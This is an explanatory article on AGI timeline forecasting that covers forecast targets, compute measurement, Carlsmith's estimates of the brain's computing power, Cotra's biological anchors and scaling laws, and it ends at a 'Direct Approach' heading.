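# AGI timelines and the arguments from compute and iterated selection

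## What an AGI timeline claims

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, read prediction markets, or extend trends in AI systems' test scores or AI companies' revenue. Others use a long-standing method based on computation. They estimate how much computation it would take to produce a human-level mind, usually by comparison with brains, biological evolution or existing AI systems, and then estimate when somebody will be able to pay for it. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) credits this approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who made such forecasts between 1988 and about 2001. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, an influential later version, gave a median date of 2050.

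### Dates as probabilities

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, although people often quote it as a single year. That year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the corresponding dates for a 10% and a 90% chance.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each published such a distribution in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026. They forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding.

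| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's and Lifland's medians differ by a year, but their 90th percentiles differ by more than twenty. All three distributions are lopsided, since the event cannot happen in the past but could take decades longer than expected. Reporting only that Lifland "expects" the Automated Coder in 2030 omits the 10% chance he gives to a date after October 2070.

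All three forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else holds and can differ a good deal from the forecaster's overall expectation. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 is more likely than not without a slowdown, but less likely than not overall. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. The heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown that autumn, so the condition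 could not be taken for granted.

A published date may also be a model's output or the forecaster's judgement after seeing that output. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, he put his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that the model left out.

### Which event

Two forecasters can hold the same beliefs about technology and still publish dates decades apart if they are predicting different events. The table lists the events that recur in this literature.

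| Target | The event |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks; each forecaster sets a threshold |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI has an effect on the economy that would rival the industrial revolution |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding |
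| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and its authors checked, defines it as performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work. The DeepMind definition requires more skill but excludes manual work, which the RAND definition may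 include.

The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky proposed the term TAI in 2016, and it was the target of Cotra's 2020 forecast. TAI is defined by its effects, so a highly capable system that nobody uses would not count. The organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when they expect HLMI. The definition of HLMI includes a condition on cost, which matters because a machine that matches a worker but costs a thousand times the wage would not replace anyone. The AI Futures Project includes a similar limit in the targets of its 2025 model, where automated coders may use at most 5% of the company's computing supply and automated AI researchers at most 1%.

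Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into everyday products and when it measurably affects labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories, for example, adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so that delay is a weak guide to how long AI will take.

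Wording can change a forecast date even when the events seem nearly the same. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time economic deployment takes. But according to the AI Futures Project, the second question asked when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which concerns feasibility rather than deployment. If so, much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people respond to the two descriptions.

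A precise definition matters most when the event seems close. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple a median that is only a few years away. The post distinguishes three thresholds for any sector of the economy. Machines reach adequacy when they can produce at least some output without people, which no tractor or harvester can do in farming today. They reach parity when removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse. The post's author guessed that AI research would take a couple of years to get from adequacy to parity and up to another year to reach supremacy. The Automated Coder is a parity milestone for one occupation at one company, so people may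 still be better than the machines at important parts of the job when it arrives.

### Measuring computation

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model handles text as tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors.

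A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A count of FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the rate, like distance in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. "Compute" is the field's informal word for computing resources measured either way, and "training compute" means the total FLOP used to train one model.

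A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly a year, to do this computation. A thousand such chips would finish in a little over eight hours. The rate is then three orders of magnitude higher (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), but the total number of operations is the same.

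Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. If researchers have learned since some base year to match earlier results with a quarter of the compute, the run above achieves what would have taken 4.8 × 10²² FLOP with the older methods. Forecasters call this larger figure the run's effective compute, which is its physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms since the base year. The measure puts hardware and algorithmic progress on one scale, but it assumes that an algorithmic gain is worth the same factor for small and large models, which may not be true.

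Early brain-based forecasts differ from later ones in using a rate of computation rather than a total. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second. A machine that matches this rate might be fast enough to run a human-level mind, but somebody still has to produce that mind. Cotra estimated the total compute needed for training, which is a larger and more uncertain quantity.

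### The compute argument

The argument from compute to a date has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some finite amount of computation is enough to produce a human-level mind.
2. Evidence from biology and from existing neural networks can bound that amount from below and above.
3. The effective compute that a developer can afford grows at a rate that forecasters can measure and project.
4. So a human-level mind should become affordable between the date when developers can pay for the lower bound and the date when they can pay for the upper one.

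The last step is to calculate the wait as (log₁₀R − log₁₀C) / g years, where C is the compute developers can afford today, R is the compute required, and g is the yearly growth in affordable compute, in orders of magnitude. In an invented example where C is 10²⁶ FLOP, R is between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP, and g is 0.5, the wait is between 4 and 16 years. Forecasters think such crude bounds are worth having because a millionfold uncertainty about R becomes a twelve-year uncertainty about the wait. The result depends just as much on g, since halving it changes the range to between 8 and 32 years. A forecaster who assigns probabilities to different values of R and g, instead of fixing them, gets a distribution over dates.

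Biological comparisons bear on the first two premises but not the third, which rests on chip prices, spending and the progress of algorithms. The human brain supports the first premise because it is a physical object with general intelligence. Evolution also lends that premise some support, since it produced such a mind at least once without a designer. For the second premise, estimates of the brain's processing rate indicate how powerful a machine must be to run a comparable mind. Multiplying that rate by the length of a childhood gives the computation a human uses to learn, which serves as a low estimate for training. It may be too low, because evolution has already shaped an infant's brain. The computation that evolution itself performed serves as a high estimate. Estimates from neural networks usually fall in between. They base the size of the network on the brain and the amount of training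 on experience with artificial systems.

The first premise is that some procedure would turn enough computation into a human-level mind. To get from the premises to a date, forecasters must also assume that researchers will have found a procedure about as efficient as that one by the time they can afford to run it.

### Why computation might be enough

Defences of that assumption usually start with *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He explained that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to work as though the supply were fixed, so they can improve a program only by adding expertise. This helps at first. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, however, far more computation becomes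 available, the added expertise stops helping, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes the program.

Sutton's cases come from four fields. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later improved on those methods, using still more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation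 grows.

The essay supports a tendency but offers no quantities, such as how much computation a human-level mind would take. Its cases are also ones in which a general method was eventually found. In Go, for example, the chess approach did not simply carry over when computers got faster, and self-play was also important. Cheap computation made the success possible, but people still had to find the method, and a chart of hardware prices would not have predicted how long that took.

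METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining research inside the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. A forecaster who tracked only physical compute would have missed this speed-up, which is a reason to use effective compute and to allow for changes in its growth rate. The finding does not imply that compute had stopped growing or mattering.

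Search, learning and evolution all appear in this debate because each is a form of selection, a process that generates variants, evaluates them and keeps the better ones as the starting point for the next round. In evolution, mutation and recombination supply the variants, survival and reproduction test them, and inheritance preserves the ones that worked. A chess program generates possible moves, scores the resulting positions and keeps the best line. Training fits the pattern more loosely, because the algorithm uses the model's errors to calculate which small adjustment of the parameters should reduce them, rather than trying changes at random. It then carries the adjusted parameters into the next step. On a computer, more computation allows more rounds or a more careful evaluation in each. How far repeated rounds can go depends on what the variants can express and what the evaluation rewards.

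## The brain's computing power and a human lifetime of learning

The compute argument depends on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, which nobody can measure directly. The brain does not carry out floating-point operations, and neuroscientists disagree about which of its processes matter for thinking. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) therefore asked the narrower question of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He compared this to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when only one brick bridge exists. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

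### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early estimates in 1988, starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting edges and movement in one small patch of the visual field. From his work on robot vision, he knew that a program needs about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. He allowed ten detections per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames in a film:

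10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements, and Moravec's budget covers none of this. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the signals of individual retinal cells in salamanders and primates. By his rough calculation, they use between 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. He suspected that the networks are larger than the task requires, because their size was a design choice.

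The factor of 100,000 is also debatable. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to 1 million times as many synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to comparing such different tissues by volume and preferred to count neurons. Moravec answered that neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Depending on all these choices, the retina method gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

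The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in several ways. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he scaled up from a program that locates sounds and got 10¹⁴, and from a simulation of part of the cerebellum and got 10¹⁵. He also gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating an individual personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for every signal that crosses a synapse.

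### Counting signals at synapses

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how many of these events happen each second and how much arithmetic it takes to model one.

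Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The average spike rate is less certain, but the brain's energy supply limits it. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If each of Kurzweil's calculations stands for one spike, his rate of 200 per second is at least 100 times too high.

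The simplest model of a spike at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith used 100 FLOP as a higher figure, enough to cover a published estimate of 40 FLOP for how the effect of a spike rises and fades, with some left over. The total is then:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

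A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Standard models use between 100 and 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and common models of this fit within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The brain also signals in other ways, including through hormone-like chemicals and non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith guessed that these add little to the total because most are slower, less precisely targeted or less common.

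The range would be too low if a faithful model had to update every synapse continually instead of only when a spike arrives. At 1,000 updates per second, even one FLOP per update requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the standard models assume. A neural network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If all 10¹¹ neurons needed that much, the brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

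This estimate of the brain's computing power could just as easily be too high. Carlsmith applied the same method to a V100, a computer chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that switch up to 10⁹ times per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP each time a transistor switched would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Brains may contain similar redundancy. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain averages over many of them.

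Neuroscientists cannot yet settle the question of the brain's computing power by building a working copy of even a very small nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions.

### Machine vision, energy and communication

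Moravec's approach is an example of what Carlsmith called functional methods. These methods start from the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith tried this with the visual cortex and EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test. The network needs 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second.

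To scale this up, he guessed that between 0.003% and 1% of the brain does comparable work, and that a network would have to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to fully match human vision. The results fell between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the range from counting spikes. He put little weight on the agreement because there may be no correct answer to what share of the visual cortex such a network replaces. The visual cortex does much besides labelling objects. In mice, for example, its activity also reflects the animal's own movements.

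Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, any operation that erases information uses a minimum amount of energy. Sandberg divided the brain's 20-watt power consumption by this minimum and concluded that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² such operations per second. The actual number is probably far lower, since another group estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum. The limit applies to operations inside the brain, though, and a digital computer might need many FLOP to imitate a chemical process that takes a neuron almost no energy. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive but thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more FLOP per second than the limit.

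The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated the rate at which signals travel between neurons, then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as several existing computers. This gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The assumption is weak because engineers chose that ratio to suit the programs they wanted to run, and evolution worked under different constraints. Carlsmith included the estimate mainly to encourage further work.

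Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He consulted more than 30 experts but warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. His figures also assume that the computer has all the memory and internal bandwidth it needs, which can be a serious constraint. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths it required and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

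### Running a mind and producing one

Moravec forecast strong AI, roughly what people now call AGI, for around 2010. He recognised that a computer also needs software, but he argued that computing power determined how fast AI advanced. The hardware arrived more or less on schedule. By one estimate, the world's fastest computer in 2013 could sustain about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practical use, several times his figure for the brain. By 2020 a single V100 GPU matched his brain figure for around $10,000, but nobody had software that would make either machine think like a person.

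The usual reply is that Moravec left out the compute needed for training. Carlsmith illustrated how large this can be with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. The network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. A forecast that includes training also covers part of the software problem, because developers use training to obtain programs they do not know how to write.

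### The lifetime anchor

To turn the brain's processing rate into a training cost, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain's total over that time is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

She called this the lifetime anchor. An anchor is a biological quantity used as a starting estimate for the compute needed to train a human-level system. The lifetime anchor was very low even in 2020, by which time AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used about 10²³ FLOP in training, at a cost of around $1 million.

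Cotra did not think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms, even if a human lifetime was the right comparison. AI systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. An inefficient design also increases the compute needed for training more than the compute needed to run the model. A network that has to be ten times as large as the brain to do the same work usually needs about ten times as much data too, so training it takes about a hundred times as much compute.

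Cotra next considered how other technologies compare with nature. A brief investigation by Paul Christiano had found that human inventions tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing than energy use. Finally, babies may be born with a grasp of faces, language and simple physics, which researchers would have to build into a machine or let it learn.

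She chose a median of about 1,000 times the anchor, "somewhat arbitrarily", which gives 10²⁷ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises her final median as about 10²⁸. The difference probably comes from a later step, in which she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies could already afford training runs in that range, or soon could, and would have paid for them if they expected transformative AI in return. This step removed about 30% of the probability in her lifetime distribution.

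In her overall forecast, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only about 5%, which was her estimate of the chance that it described the true requirement. Part of the reason was the same market argument. If the anchor was right, a company had a good chance of training a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and investors had failed to notice. World economic growth might then jump straight from about 3% a year to 30%, whereas most technologies have developed more gradually.

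She also saw only two ways for the anchor to be right, and considered both unlikely. A model with a thousandth or less of the brain's processing power might be enough, if it could also learn from very short tasks. Or researchers might discover within two to five years how to train a brain-sized model on far less data than current trends implied. She put most of her probability on larger requirements, which she inferred from neural networks and from evolution.

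### The anchor and actual training runs

Developers have since passed the simple estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP by a wide margin. Google trained PaLM, a language model released in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Published estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, near 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, near 5 × 10²⁶. Uncertainty about the brain's processing rate does not change the result much, as the lifetime totals for different rates show.

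| Brain's processing rate | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with actual training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | A tenth of AlphaStar |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | Less than half of PaLM |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | Five times GPT-4, a fifth of Grok 4 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | About 2,000 times Grok 4 |

Training Grok 4 took more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, unless the brain performs more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the whole range Carlsmith got from counting spikes. None of these models has had an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution. A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough with the methods developers used.

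Training runs have only recently reached the range of Cotra's adjusted estimate. The estimate assumes 2020 algorithms, and Epoch AI reports that she expected algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years. At that rate, training Grok 4 took the equivalent of roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, slightly above her initial median of 10²⁷ and below her final one of 10²⁸. If the lifetime hypothesis gave a 40% chance of transformative AI by now and all the other hypotheses gave almost none, not having seen it yet would lower the weight on the lifetime anchor from 5% to about 3%. The reduction should be even smaller if a capable model needs several years to affect the economy.

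The plain figure may have failed because it leaves out what evolution contributed over hundreds of millions of years. If developers had to repeat evolution's search, they could need around 10⁴¹ FLOP, by Cotra's estimate. But whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Moravec pointed out that this is far too little to specify each of the brain's synapses. The inheritance must therefore be fairly compact, perhaps a general layout, some learning rules and a few built-in expectations. Researchers might find something equivalent without repeating the search, though nobody knows how much trial and error that would take.

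Another possibility is that current algorithms learn less from each FLOP than a brain does. GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading are evidence for this, although a child's head start from evolution could explain some of the same gap. If inefficient learning is the main problem, 10²⁴ FLOP is a poor prediction of the compute that training requires today but a reasonable indication of what it could eventually require. Grok 4's training compute equals about 500 human lifetimes of learning at the central estimate. Someone who discovered how to make algorithms learn as efficiently as a child could then train a human-level system on hardware that several companies already own, and a forecast based only on hardware trends would not predict it.

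The anchor may also have been roughly right, and human-level AI may be closer than the economic record suggests. Cotra never expected 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough, and training runs near her adjusted medians of 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP are only now becoming possible. Lifland and colleagues think that, without a slowdown, AI will likely surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. The largest training runs by then will probably be within one or two orders of magnitude of Grok 4's, so if that happens, the true requirement would be much nearer to the lifetime anchor than to the larger estimates to which she gave most of her weight.

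## Training requirements inferred from neural networks

The simple lifetime estimate is realistic only if machines learn about as efficiently as children do. Forecasters who doubt this can instead take measurements of how a neural network's performance changes with its size and training data, and extrapolate to the training needed for a network as capable as a person.

### How error falls with size and data

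Researchers usually write the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula gives the cost of a training run but not the quality of the resulting model. For that, researchers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used version in 2022:

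L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. A/N^α is the extra error from too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from too little training text.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses central values of A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, which costs 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, then has an excess error of

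306/(10¹⁰)^0.34 + 411/(2 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40.

Most of the excess comes from the shortage of data. A smaller model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 570 billion tokens, uses the same compute and reduces the excess to 0.38, the lowest this amount of compute allows. Halving that takes about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as many tokens, or roughly 90 times the compute.

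Estimates of the best balance between model size and training data have changed. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found a power of about 0.50 (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*). With a hundred times the compute, a developer following the earlier result would make the model 29 times larger, while one following the later result would make it only 10 times larger and use the rest to train on more data.

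### Cotra's neural network anchors

Cotra, writing before the later result appeared, assumed that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate of the brain's processing rate. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.

To convert this rate into a number of parameters, she noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they produce an output. She guessed that a model would need to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs per second, based on how often synapses receive signals, how fast people speak and how quickly they react. The model would then have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

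Under her scaling rule, a model with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8 training samples, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for this model. If data had to grow in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies, extrapolating from a model the size of GPT-3 would give about four times as many. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how long each sample has to be.

Cotra called this length the effective horizon length. As AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition, it is how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to it improved or worsened performance. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token. A model that learns to manage a research project might have to wait months of subjective time to find out whether a change helped. The training requirement is therefore

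10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples × H seconds per sample = 6.5 × 10³⁰ × H FLOP.

Since she considered any horizon from one second to many years plausible, Cotra split the range into three cases.

| Case | Range of H | Middle value | Formula at the middle value | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
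| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Her medians differ from the simple products because she combined whole probability distributions for the inputs. Even the short case requires about 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### How long the horizon has to be

Cotra expected short-horizon training to be enough for much useful work. Customer service, routine programming and scheduling all divide into short tasks with clear feedback, and she thought it likely that models trained this way could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human labour.

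She was less sure that they could transform the economy. To replace people across many jobs, or to do the hardest parts of science, a model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training algorithms had not come much closer to this in decades, so she concluded that developers would probably have to train models to learn efficiently, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so the training horizon might need to be equally long.

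Learning to play new video games as quickly as a person does was her test case. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. That price could explain why nobody had produced such a model.

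But developers may be able to shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward a step that is likely to pay off later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning, chain them into a long argument, and then train on the conclusion, which is roughly how the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from its own search. Some skills, such as the rules of arithmetic, carry over from short problems to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game *Dota 2* beat human players using a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

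Training will probably mix samples of many lengths. H is then an average, which a few long samples can dominate. If 1% of the samples take a year each and the rest take a second, the average is more than three days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the samples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes with q = 0.8 and 4.4 years with q = 0.2. She found little evidence for choosing between such values, and thought differing intuitions about them explained much of the disagreement over timelines.

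Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in a small experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Their network labelled handwritten digits and received a reward for each correct label. The training algorithm scored each answer partly by the rewards for later answers, over windows of up to 256 digits. Those later rewards were unrelated to the answer, so a longer window made the feedback noisier. Lengthening the window mostly changed the constant in the relation between compute and the best model size and had little effect on the exponent. The result supports Cotra's choice to treat the horizon as a multiplier, at least for windows of up to 256 steps in a toy task. Her long-horizon case applies the same assumption to a billion seconds.

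Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that both ends of the range now look wrong. AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but they have not transformed the economy, so a horizon of seconds is too short. A horizon of years seems unnecessary because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks.

The argument against horizons of years is reasonable, but the one against horizons of seconds rests on a confusion between the length of task a model can complete and the delay before it gets feedback in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting single tokens now complete tasks that take hours, which is some evidence for short-horizon training. The short-horizon case also requires about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and nobody has reached the equivalent. Even if algorithms have become three times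 as efficient every year since 2020, the rate Astral Codex Ten reports, training Grok 4 was equivalent to only about 10²⁹ FLOP.

### The genome anchor

Training with a long horizon would take much less compute if the model had fewer parameters. Because evolution selected among compact genomes instead of adjusting each synapse, Cotra based her genome anchor on a model with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. She kept the same data rule and the processing rate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, and assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Her median estimate was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than in the long-horizon case.

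She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary networks. Researchers would need to understand how genes direct the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good. Nobody knew whether existing training methods could search such a compact design.

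Cotra found another reading more plausible, in which an ordinary large network might need long-horizon feedback only for a compact core of abilities, and the size of the genome may indicate how large that core is. But a mouse's genome holds about as much information as a human's. If one hour-long sample per byte were enough, a mouse-sized model could learn to master new video games for $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

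### The Direct Approach

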